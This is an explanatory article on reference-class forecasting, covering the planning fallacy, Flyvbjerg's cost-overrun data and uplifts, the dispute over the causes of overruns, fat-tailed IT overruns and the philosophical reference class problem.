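# Reference-class forecasting: from the planning fallacy to AI timelines

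## Why plans run over time and over budget

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a project will turn out from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects, instead of from the details of its plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979 as a remedy for the optimism they saw in people's forecasts of their own work. From 2004 the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg made it a budgeting tool for railways, roads and other large public projects, and several governments now use it. People who forecast artificial intelligence also use it to estimate when AI will be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but they disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count.

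This kind of correction is useful only if ordinary forecasts err in a predictable direction. They mostly do, but the reasons are much less settled.

### The curriculum team

The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's own work, and its best-known early account is in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). In 1976 Kahneman belonged to a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how many months it would take to get a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to recall how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared after reaching the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that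 had finished in less than seven more years or taken more than ten. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team took about eight more years to finish.

The forecasts on the slips of paper were an *inside view*, a forecast based on the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the likely obstacles. The expert's answer was an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. The other teams were the *reference class*, and their 40% failure rate was a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in the class.

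Kahneman's later account, *Beware the ‘inside view’*, adds that minutes before recalling those failures, the expert had written down an estimate as hopeful as everybody else's. He knew the record but had never connected it to the forecast. The others were extrapolating from two finished chapters, which were easier than the ones to come. They could not foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic problems that would hold them up. Each was too unlikely to include in a plan, but the chance that something of the sort would happen over several years was high.

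The story is very weak evidence because the reference class was one man's memory of a few teams, and Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke. For better evidence, we need many forecasts checked against actual completion dates.

### Students and their deadlines

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late or over budget. That knowledge distinguishes the fallacy from simple optimism. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) includes a classroom survey in which students reported that they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than they expected.

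In Study 1 the researchers telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished within the study period had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and only 48.7% met even that one. Students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The predictions were therefore a good guide to who would finish sooner, but they were too short on average, and a record of past cases might correct that kind of error.

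Participants may have given optimistic predictions just to impress the caller, so some participants in Study 2 were told in advance that the researchers would compare their predictions with the outcomes. Telling them this made no difference. For school assignments due to be done within the week, students were on average 74% certain they would finish by the date they predicted, but they took 10.7 days rather than the predicted 5.8.

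In Study 3, 78 students thought aloud as they predicted when they would finish an assignment. Of the thoughts they voiced, 71% were plans for the work, 3% concerned problems that might come up, and 7% concerned past experience, mostly past success. When asked afterwards to explain an occasion when they had run late, the students blamed causes that were more temporary and more specific to the occasion than the causes they gave for a friend's lateness. Explaining past delays this way lets people know they have run late before without learning from it.

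Study 4 matters most for the rest of the subject because Buehler and colleagues used it to test a remedy. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when they finished. One group only predicted a date. Another first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this too, then worked out the date they would finish if they kept to their habit, and described a plausible way that could happen.

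| Group | Average underestimate | Average absolute error | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.3 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 1.0 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled it and linked it to the task | 0.1 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering past experience did not remove the bias by itself. Linking that experience to the task nearly eliminated the bias, but the typical forecast was still off by as much as before. Forecasts that were too long now balanced those that were too short. Someone who pays for a hundred projects gains a lot from this because the errors tend to cancel out, while a student with one thesis gains less.

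The students said that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this exercise nearly three days before a one-week deadline and about five days before a two-week one. If they had predicted exactly what their remembered base rate implied, they would have been far too pessimistic. The third group had also imagined a slower course of events, which alone may have produced its result. No group did only that, so the experiment can't rule this out.

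People anticipate other people's delays more readily than their own. In Study 5, observers predicted when students from the prediction-only group of Study 4 would finish. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2.4% of the students. The observers still erred by at least as much as the students, but by overestimating the time.

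People sometimes do draw on past experience when estimating how long a task will take. In *Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Task Completion Time Estimates*, Thomas (2004) ran nine laboratory experiments with puzzles and construction toys and found that people who had already done all or much of a task estimated its duration more accurately. He took this as evidence against Kahneman and Tversky's account. Accuracy also depended on the task's length, with some overestimation of tasks lasting up to four or five minutes and underestimation of those lasting eight to sixteen. Having done the same task minutes earlier provides a nearly ideal reference class, which few people building a railway have.

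### The record of large projects

The students had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, but public works involve more money and more temptation to do so. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion and completed between 1927 and 1998. They compared each project's final construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. The *cost overrun* is the difference as a percentage of the estimate.

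Rail projects cost 45% more than estimated on average, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Across all three types, 86% of projects went over their estimates. Overruns varied widely (the standard deviation for bridges and tunnels was 62 percentage points), so the average is a poor guide to any single project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found no improvement in the estimates over the 70 years the data covered.

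Flyvbjerg later called the pattern the "iron law of megaprojects". The law holds that projects costing a billion dollars or more repeatedly run over budget and over time, and deliver less than their promoters promised. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) contains an early version, the slogan "over budget, over time, over and over again". It cites 44 urban rail projects with average overruns of 45% and half the forecast passengers.

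*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, gives more recent figures for average cost overruns: 40% for rail, 73% for information technology, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. The widest comparison it cites, by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner in 2023, covers 25 types of project, with average overruns from 1% to 238%. The label "iron law" therefore fits the types with the largest overruns much better than those with the smallest.

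Some researchers also find far smaller overruns for transport. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) cites a 2004 study by Odeck that found an average overrun of only 7.9%, and a 1999 Dutch study in which cost estimates were judged fairly reliable. According to *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Molin, van Wee and Flyvbjerg, 2013), studies' averages differ mainly because some use nominal prices, which include inflation, and others use real prices, which exclude it.

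### Optimism, lying or honest error

There are three competing explanations for overruns. The first is *optimism bias*, a sincere tendency to expect better outcomes than experience warrants. The students made the same mistake on a smaller scale. The second is *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to get a project approved. The third is that the error may be honest, because big projects are complex and change in scope after approval, so nobody could have priced everything in advance.

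In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained low cost estimates. They argued that honest errors would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, but underestimates were significantly more common (p < 0.001). If planners were merely optimistic, decades of experience should have taught them to estimate better. The remaining possibility was that promoters had learned that low estimates win approval. The researchers added that they were not offering final proof.

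Both steps are weaker than they look. The statistical test rules out errors that fall evenly on both sides, but honest surprises can fall mostly on one side, because projects gain noise barriers and safety features more often than they lose them. Selection could also produce lopsided errors. If estimates are right on average but governments prefer proposals that look cheap, the approved projects will include a disproportionate number of accidental underestimates and will overrun on average, even if nobody was biased or lied.

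Study 3 suggests that people can fail to learn from their own record by treating each failure as a special case. Planners of big projects also get feedback very slowly, since 10 to 15 years commonly pass between the start of planning and the start of operations. By 2009 Flyvbjerg had changed his position. With Garbuio and Lovallo, he described delusion and deception as complementary and proposed a way to judge which dominates. Delusion should be more common where feedback is rare or unclear, and deception where the forecaster profits from an optimistic number. Weather forecasters get quick feedback and have no reason to lie, and their forecasts show little bias. Delusion seems to explain the optimism of small-firm owners, who have every reason to judge their own prospects accurately. A third of them regard success as certain, yet more than 80% of such ventures fail.

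Rail overruns are about twice as large as road overruns, and incentives may be part of the reason. Rail schemes typically compete with one another for grants, whereas road funding tends to arrive as a block, so rail promoters have more to gain from a low estimate. In a study of 234 projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite, deliberate slanting was a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But road building is also more common, so road planners get more practice, and the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of incentives from those of experience.

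Martin Wachs interviewed American transit planners in the 1980s, and they repeatedly told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. In later British research, a planner told Flyvbjerg and a consultancy much the same: "You will often as a planner know the real costs." This testimony shows that some planners lie, but it can't establish how much of a 45% overrun comes from lying. Wachs also acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

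Planners' private estimates, written down before approval, would be better evidence, but they are hard to get. If they came close to the final cost while the published estimates did not, that would point to misrepresentation. If they were just as low as the published ones, optimism or honest error would remain possible. One could then check whether similar costs to those that pushed the project over budget had turned up regularly in earlier projects. If so, someone could have allowed for them.

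### The dispute over the data

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) made the sharpest attack on the 2002 study in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. Fourteen authors replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), which was only slightly more polite. Apart from the insults, the two sides had three real disagreements.

One criticism was that the 258 projects were unrepresentative and too few, and that the study needed 383. The critics were wrong about the number, because when a population is much larger than the sample, its size has almost no bearing on how many cases a study needs. They were right that the sample was unrepresentative, but the 2002 paper had already conceded this. Its authors had used every project for which they could find reliable data, and they expected this to make overruns look smaller, because managers with bad records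 have reason to withhold their figures. Swedish road projects from the national auditor, where such concealment did not seem to be a problem, supported them by showing higher overruns than the roads in the full sample. The reply added that larger datasets of 806 and then 2,062 projects had confirmed the original results. Outsiders cannot easily test this, because confidentiality agreements often keep the data private.

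The critics also cited against the finding a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects came in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the institute had dropped 56 outliers from a database of 542 projects and had assumed there were no early overruns where early figures were missing. They also pointed to one of Love's own earlier papers, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects overran. These are good replies, and it is hard to justify leaving the worst cases out of a study of overruns.

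The quarrel over the baseline is different, because there both sides can be right. Take an invented tram line with a final cost of $700 million, all in constant prices:

| Baseline | Estimate | Measured overrun |
|---|---|---|
| First outline of the scheme | $400 million | 75% |
| Decision to build | $500 million | 40% |
| Contract award, after design changes | $650 million | 8% |

The tram is the same in every row. If inflation then raised the cash cost to $805 million, the overrun measured against the approved $500 million would be 61%.

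Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred to measure overruns from the budget at contract award, which is sensible for judging a contractor. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors used the estimate at the decision to build because they wanted to know whether the people approving a project had been given a truthful figure. Their baseline is better for that purpose, which is also what matters to anyone using past projects to forecast a new one at the moment of approval. A figure such as "40% over budget" means very little unless the baseline is stated.

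Promoters understand that the size of an overrun depends on which budget it is measured against and which costs are counted. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) records that the management of Denmark's Great Belt link and of the Øresund link to Sweden objected to the overruns calculated for their projects. They wanted to exclude design changes that politicians had approved and to measure from a later budget. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) reports that London won the 2012 Olympics with one estimate, roughly doubled it two years later, finished slightly below the new figure, and announced that the Games had come in under budget.

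The two camps never fully agreed on causes. The critics blamed changes of scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted these as causes but not as root causes. They argued that planners know scope grows, yet consistently underestimate how much. This is a fair reply where the growth is regular enough to predict. But they assumed that repeated underestimates must come from planners' bias or a motive to underestimate, which is the point in dispute. The skew in the data cannot settle it, for the reasons above.

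In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy as an explanation of overruns rested on methodological artefacts. By 2022, Ika, Love and Pinto had moved to a middle position. Cantarelli and colleagues summarise it in their review as the view that bias and error act together and jointly explain poor performance better than either does alone. They call the science "far from settled". Their verdict carries some weight because they include both Cantarelli, who had signed the 2018 reply, and Pinto, who had written with the critics.

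### The Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating costs was often lucky. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he proposed the principle of the Hiding Hand, according to which people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ingenuity in dealing with them. As a result, they start worthwhile projects that an accurate forecast would have scared them away from, and then cope with the difficulties as they arise.

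Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, see the first half of Hirschman's claim as a version of the planning fallacy. In their "malevolent" version, the difficulties are also hidden, but the promised benefits are exaggerated too, so no unexpected gains offset the extra cost. Telling the two versions apart requires data on benefits, and Flyvbjerg's test of Hirschman's claim, *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), used the set of 2,062 projects, which covers both costs and benefits. He concluded that projects typically have both cost overruns and benefit shortfalls.

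Philipp Lepenies, Graham Room and Lavagnon Ika all objected. Flyvbjerg replied in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018). He granted that the Hiding Hand exists, in the sense that higher benefits sometimes outweigh higher costs, but denied Hirschman's claim that this is typical.

Flyvbjerg has much more evidence about what is typical. But even if happy accidents are rare, a few projects of enormous value could in principle make up for many poor ones. Hirschman's defenders can also point to good projects that were never built because an honest estimate stopped them, since no dataset of completed projects includes these. However, an objection in the 2002 study to planners who skew their estimates for the public good applies here too. A project approved on a false estimate may take money from another that would have returned more, and that other project would also be missing from the data.

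## Turning the record of past projects into a forecast

Planners who know that projects like theirs usually overrun still have to decide how much to raise their estimates. That depends on how well their own judgment predicts the project's outcome. Kahneman and Tversky's original procedure includes a numerical estimate of this, while the simpler procedure that governments adopted gives their judgment almost no weight.

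### Five steps for forecasting a book's sales

Kahneman and Tversky set out the procedure in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a technical report for the US Defense Department. One of their examples is a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book. The better-known version appeared in 1979.

1. Choose a reference class, such as books of the same general type.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Here the average book sells 4,000 copies.
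3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The editor likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Assess predictability, which is the correlation (ρ) between such guesses and actual sales. An editor with no records can ask how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, predictability is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
5. Move the guess toward the class average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

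If the editor's impressions had no predictive value, ρ would be 0 and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000. If they predicted sales perfectly, the guess of 12,000 would need no correction. Editors need the correction because someone who ranks a manuscript in the top 5% tends to forecast sales in the top 5% too, without allowing for error in that impression.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the shortcut in step 4 is crude. If impressions and sales both followed bell curves, picking the better seller 80% of the time would imply a correlation of about 0.8 and a forecast of about 10,500. In that case, the shortcut would lead an editor to correct too much.

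A similar rule sets the width of the forecast's range. When people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. To correct this, Kahneman and Tversky proposed taking the range that covers, say, 90% of the reference class and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²). A predictability (ρ) of 0.6 narrows the range by 20%, and a predictability of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%. The rule assumes normal distributions, which don't fit some kinds of project.

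Forecasts pulled toward the average will almost never predict a bestseller. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but argued that anyone who predicts bestsellers on weak evidence will get a few right but also make many false predictions. They also warned that no one had yet systematically evaluated their procedures.

### From five steps to three

Kahneman and Tversky noticed that the costs of very different projects are hard to compare, but percentage overruns are easier. Flyvbjerg (2006) used these percentages in a three-step forecasting method in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their overruns, and places the new project in that distribution.

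This method drops the expert's guess, the measure of predictability and the correction. Planners still supply the cost estimate, but the past projects alone determine the percentage added to it. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, predictability is zero, so nothing the planners believe about their railway counts as evidence that it will overrun less than others. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller percentage only if the planners can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. That is harsh, but it makes sense when the people with inside knowledge also want the project approved.

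The percentage added to the estimate is called an *uplift*. The uplift for a 10% risk of overrun is the smallest overrun that 90% of past projects did not exceed. Flyvbjerg's figures come from 46 rail and 172 road projects, with overruns measured from the decision to build and adjusted for inflation.

| Accepted risk of overrun | Rail uplift | Rail estimate of £100m becomes | Road uplift | Road estimate of £100m becomes |
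|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £140m | 15% | £115m |
| 20% | 57% | £157m | 32% | £132m |
| 10% | 68% | £168m | 45% | £145m |

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level for funders with many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, and the stricter levels for a single project that has no extra money to draw on. The advice to large funders is slightly off, because their total bill depends on the average overrun, and a few very large overruns can pull the average well above the median. The gap between average and median is small for rail but very large for IT.

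### The Edinburgh tram and the British rules

In 2003 the UK Treasury revised the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, and told departments to correct for optimism using data from past projects. The Department for Transport published Flyvbjerg's uplifts in August 2004 and required local authorities to take them into account when applying for funds.

The first recorded use came that October, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the proposed Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had added 25% to a base estimate of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. With the new uplifts, Arup calculated £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects at the point of approval and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

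Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the tram's eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. This lies between the 40% and 57% uplifts, so it is consistent with the rail record. It is a weak test, though, because one outcome can't validate a distribution and the amounts in pounds are not comparable after the plan changed. The 2007 business case covered a route from the airport to Newhaven, at £498 million.

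The promoters, meanwhile, had abandoned the outside view in stages. In 2005 they cut a standard uplift from 44% to 24%, arguing that they were making progress in managing 237 identified risks. They had also classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category for which the supporting study had data on only three projects, all roads. By 2007 they had dropped the uplift and relied on their own risk analysis, in which experts list what could go wrong, guess the odds and costs, and have a computer simulate the combinations. They concluded that a 15% allowance gave them 90% certainty, but the record of past rail projects implied that they needed an allowance of about 70%.

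The promoters would still have allowed too little if they had followed the official rule. For a project at that stage, the department asked for the average result of the project's own risk analysis plus 6%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put this at £72.6 million for the two planned phases, against the £51.6 million the promoters had allowed, but it was still only 14% of the base cost. The department's rail uplifts fell from 66% when planners first defined a project to 40% when they chose among options and 6% once they had developed the design. Flyvbjerg, however, had measured the overruns in his data from the decision to build, after most of that planning was over. He had a stake in this verdict because he had helped produce the uplifts, but the mismatch between the uplifts and his data is clear from the figures.

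The department's guidance still included the same scale in December 2015. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, the Treasury's 2022 Green Book also allows a lower uplift on the grounds of risk management, the argument Edinburgh's promoters used.

Denmark followed Britain in making the method mandatory for large rail and road projects. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, list Sweden, Switzerland, Norway, the Netherlands, South Africa and Australia among the governments that have used it on individual projects, and Cantarelli and colleagues add Germany. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how STEP, a British fusion power programme, applies the method using records from fission plants, space missions and other difficult projects, since there are no past fusion plants to use.

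In 2012 an official at the British transport department told Flyvbjerg that project costs were staying under control and that the uplifts now looked too high. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because raising a budget makes an overrun less likely even if forecasting hasn't improved.

### Sponsors who expect the uplift

Cantarelli and colleagues report the objection that sponsors can lower their estimates when they know an uplift is coming. Suppose a promoter privately expects a railway to cost £140 million but wants the published figure to be £100 million. If a 40% uplift will be added, the promoter can submit about £71 million and still get the published figure they want. If the railway then costs £140 million, it enters the record with an overrun of 96%, which pushes up the uplift for later projects, including those whose promoters give honest estimates.

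So the uplift corrects optimism much better than it corrects strategic misrepresentation. Flyvbjerg recognised this problem in 2006 and called for independent reviews and for penalties, possibly criminal, for people who consistently produce misleading forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that one team should make the estimate and another apply the uplift. The second team would still need a way to tell whether the first had deliberately lowered the estimate.

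The opposite danger is that managers will spend a large reserve because it is there. Flyvbjerg conceded this too, and recommended tight contracts and strict cost control alongside the uplift.

### When the average is unstable

Uplifts work best when past overruns cluster within a reasonable range, and IT overruns do not. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project met its budget, but the average project cost 1.8 times its estimate. An organisation that budgeted each of these projects for even odds of overrun would have added no uplift and would have run 80% over budget on average.

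The difference comes from a *fat tail*, meaning extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. The tail consists of 495 projects that cost more than twice their estimates. That is about 11% of the 4,677 projects, although the paper gives the share as 26.5%.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that these projects approximately follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same proportion each time the value doubles. With their estimates, the share of tail projects that cost more than x times the budget is (x/2)^−1.3. About 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their budget therefore cost more than four times their budget, and about 41% of those cost more than eight times. Under a normal distribution, this percentage would shrink rapidly with each doubling, and it would be practically impossible for a project to cost eight times its budget.

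This makes the average unstable. The largest overrun in the data was a small software customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. Removing that project from the 4,677 would lower the average overrun from 80% to about 74%. A larger sample would probably contain an even larger overrun, because the expected size of the largest overrun grows with the sample size to the power of 0.77. With ten times as many projects, it would be about six times as large.

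A power law with a tail this fat has infinite variance in theory, so the usual formulas for a margin of error don't work. Part of the tail fits an even fatter power law, whose theoretical average is also infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the average IT overrun "does not exist". That is too strong in practice, since real organisations eventually run out of money or cancel the project. But the fat tail does undermine the correction in the book example, which pulls the forecast toward a class average and so needs that average to be reasonably stable. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) makes this point about the Olympic Games, where it is better to expect a new record overrun than a return to normal.

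Doubling every IT budget would still leave about a one in nine chance of overrun, and an overrun could be ruinous. Instead of budgeting for extreme overruns, Flyvbjerg and Gardner therefore advise planners to find their most likely causes and remove them in advance. One such cause may be trouble that spreads between connected components. When the IT study's researchers simulated a system of 300 components that behaved this way, the simulated overruns also had a fat tail. The researchers did not test the mechanism on real projects, but their result suggests building from parts that can fail separately.

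*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) compares overruns on modular and other projects in a sample of 11,011. Solar farms, which consist of many identical panels, overran by 1% on average, while nuclear waste stores overran by 233%. The contrast fits the theory that modular projects overrun less, but waste stores differ from solar farms in many other ways, so splitting one into modules might not help much. Cantarelli and colleagues add that nobody has a good way to calculate how much a given precaution should reduce the uplift. Promoters may also overestimate their precautions, as Edinburgh's seem to have done when they believed they had dealt with their largest risks.

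### Lower bias and lower error

In the experiment by Buehler and colleagues, forecasts lost nearly all their bias, but the typical error stayed as large as before. Uplifts have a similar limit, because adding the same percentage to every estimate does not account for differences between projects.

The averages and standard deviations in Flyvbjerg (2005), *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, give a rough estimate of how much an uplift reduces forecast error. For rail, the average overrun is 44.7% and the standard deviation is 38.4 percentage points. Bias and scatter together give a root-mean-square error of √(44.7² + 38.4²), or about 59 points. An uplift equal to the average overrun removes the bias and leaves 38 points, a reduction of about a third. For bridges and tunnels, which have a smaller average overrun and more scatter, the error falls only from 71 points to 62.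 Both results overstate the improvement, because the uplift comes from the same projects that it corrects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their Hong Kong study. They left out each of 18 road projects in turn, calculated uplifts from the other 17, and checked whether these would have covered the missing project. The uplift for a 50% risk was enough in 9 cases, and the uplift for a 20% risk was enough in 14. They took this as validation, but the first result was guaranteed, because in any set of 18 different numbers, exactly nine are each below the median of the other 17. The second result was almost guaranteed. A real test would use earlier projects to forecast later ones.

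Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference-class forecasting and found the evidence generally favourable, with some important exceptions. Bayram and Al-Jibouri applied uplifts to 420 public buildings in Turkey and got forecasts closer to the final costs. In a related paper, they found that the method did best before the design stage, and that statistical models such as simple regression did better once detailed estimates were available. This makes sense because a detailed design contains information about the individual building.

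In a study of 23 construction projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference-class forecasting gave more accurate, timely and stable forecasts than either computer simulation of risks or earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. The stability result means little, since the method makes one forecast at the start and never changes it. Park also reported better results with reference classes than with simulation, but he compared British projects that used reference classes with American projects that used simulation, so national differences could explain his result.

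The method helps little where estimates have little bias. Fridgeirsson studied 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no urgent need for the road authority to switch, because its estimates were already fairly accurate. Themsen followed a Danish megaproject costing billions of kroner and concluded that the method had not improved its estimates. He blamed the politics and subjective judgments involved in making any estimate, including one with an uplift. This is a single case, but it shows that the original problem can persist even when the procedure is mandatory.

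Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested the method on people's personal projects. In her first two studies, with 322 participants, people reported that they usually finished slightly later than they predicted, but knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic. In four more studies, with 1,425 participants in total, she asked some of them to recall similar past projects and when they had finished them. Predictions became less biased in three of the four. She considered the method especially promising when people recalled how late they had finished compared with their own predictions. Buehler and colleagues had asked their students to recall this compared with a deadline instead. Less biased predictions are not necessarily more accurate individually.

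The difference between bias and error also matters for deciding what to build. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan examined how the method would have affected decisions on 57 hydropower dams financed by the World Bank. It would have prevented losses by blocking some bad dams, but it would also have blocked some good ones, and it would not have improved the economic performance of the dams as a group. A uniform uplift rejects any dam whose expected benefits only narrowly exceed its costs, including dams that would have turned out well. Telling the good dams from the bad takes information about each dam, which the three-step version leaves out.

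In simulated decisions, Bordley started with a forecast from the reference class and updated it with a model of the specific project. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either the class or the model alone. Cantarelli and colleagues think such hybrids are promising, but most have been tested on only a few real projects.

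## Choosing the comparison cases

Every uplift depends on which past projects go into it, and someone has to choose them. Suppose a city plans a tramway that runs partly underground and will hire a contractor with long experience of trams. The city wants to know the chance that the final cost will exceed the estimate by more than half. These invented records give four answers:

| Class of past projects | Number of projects | Share that overran by more than half |
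|---|---|---|
| All rail | 200 | 30% |
| Rail with tunnels | 40 | 50% |
| Rail with an experienced contractor | 50 | 10% |
| Rail with tunnels and an experienced contractor | 2 | 0% |

All four rates are correct, and the tramway belongs to all four classes. This is an example of the *reference class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the records alone don't determine which rate to use. The logician John Venn described the problem in 1876, using the chance that a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis would live to sixty-one.

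Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the tramway, this rules out the class of all rail projects, because two narrower classes have reasonable records. But neither of those contains the other, and the risk is 50% in one and 10% in the other. Only two projects belong to both, too few for reliable statistics. Reichenbach's rule also depends on what counts as reliable, so a promoter who wants a low figure can decide that 50 projects are enough and 40 are too few.

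Courts have faced the same difficulty. After officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin in 1991, his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. Prosecutors estimated this from the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK over the same period. Legal scholars have argued ever since about whether that was the right group.

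One proposed solution is to match cases on every feature that affects the outcome and ignore the rest. This works for house prices, because there are thousands of sales from which to learn which features matter, such as the number of bathrooms. A forecaster with data on only forty tunnels can't tell which features of a tunnel matter.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the main interpretations of probability all face versions of the reference class problem. The frequency interpretation defines a probability as how often something happens in a class, so one has to choose the class. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, which depends on how one divides up the cases. On the logical interpretation, it measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so one has to decide which evidence to include. The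 propensity interpretation treats it as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so one has to specify the set-up.

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But then 10% and 50% are equally acceptable for the tramway, and the city has no basis for choosing between them. If subjectivists also require beliefs to match known frequencies, they again have to choose a reference class.

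Hájek argued that every probability is relative to some condition. The risk is 50% given that the project is a tunnel and 10% given that the contractor is experienced, and there is no unconditional risk to discover. He conceded that this doesn't tell us which condition to use when making a decision.

### Broad classes and narrow ones

In practice, forecasters trade off how similar the cases are against how many there are. Suppose 200 rail projects have overruns with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and nine of them are underground tram projects with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of an average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, is about 3 points for all 200 projects and 10 for the nine tram projects. The nine therefore give a better estimate of the average for underground trams only if that average differs from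 the general rail average by more than about 10 points. The forecaster has to judge the size of that difference mostly from the same nine projects.

In a study of 52 projects described by Cantarelli and colleagues, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) found that matching on more properties made the forecasts more accurate but the results less reliable, because fewer projects matched. In an earlier study, Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes for one construction project, ranging from all construction to office finishing works. Reference-class forecasting beat the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

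Kahneman and Tversky discussed the same choice for forecasting a book's sales. The class of all hard-cover novels is large but varied. An author's previous books are a natural comparison, but there may be too few of them to show how well or badly a book can sell. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

Their switch from costs to percentage overruns makes a broad class more useful, because overruns depend heavily on how realistic the planning was, and people plan a new radar and a new drug in similar ways. Similarity still matters, though, because the estimates themselves now have to be comparable. Britain's official uplifts didn't match the stage that Edinburgh's tram estimate had reached, and adding more similar tram projects to the class wouldn't have fixed that mismatch.

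For companies, the obvious class may also be the wrong one. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003), quoted at length in *The outside view*, gave the example of a chemical company planning an olefin plant with a new processing technology. Its managers would naturally compare it with existing olefin plants. They might make a better forecast by comparing it with other chemical plants that used new technology, because the novelty may affect the outcome more than the product does. This is good advice, but following it requires some knowledge of why plants go wrong, which is the sort of detail the outside view was supposed to leave out.

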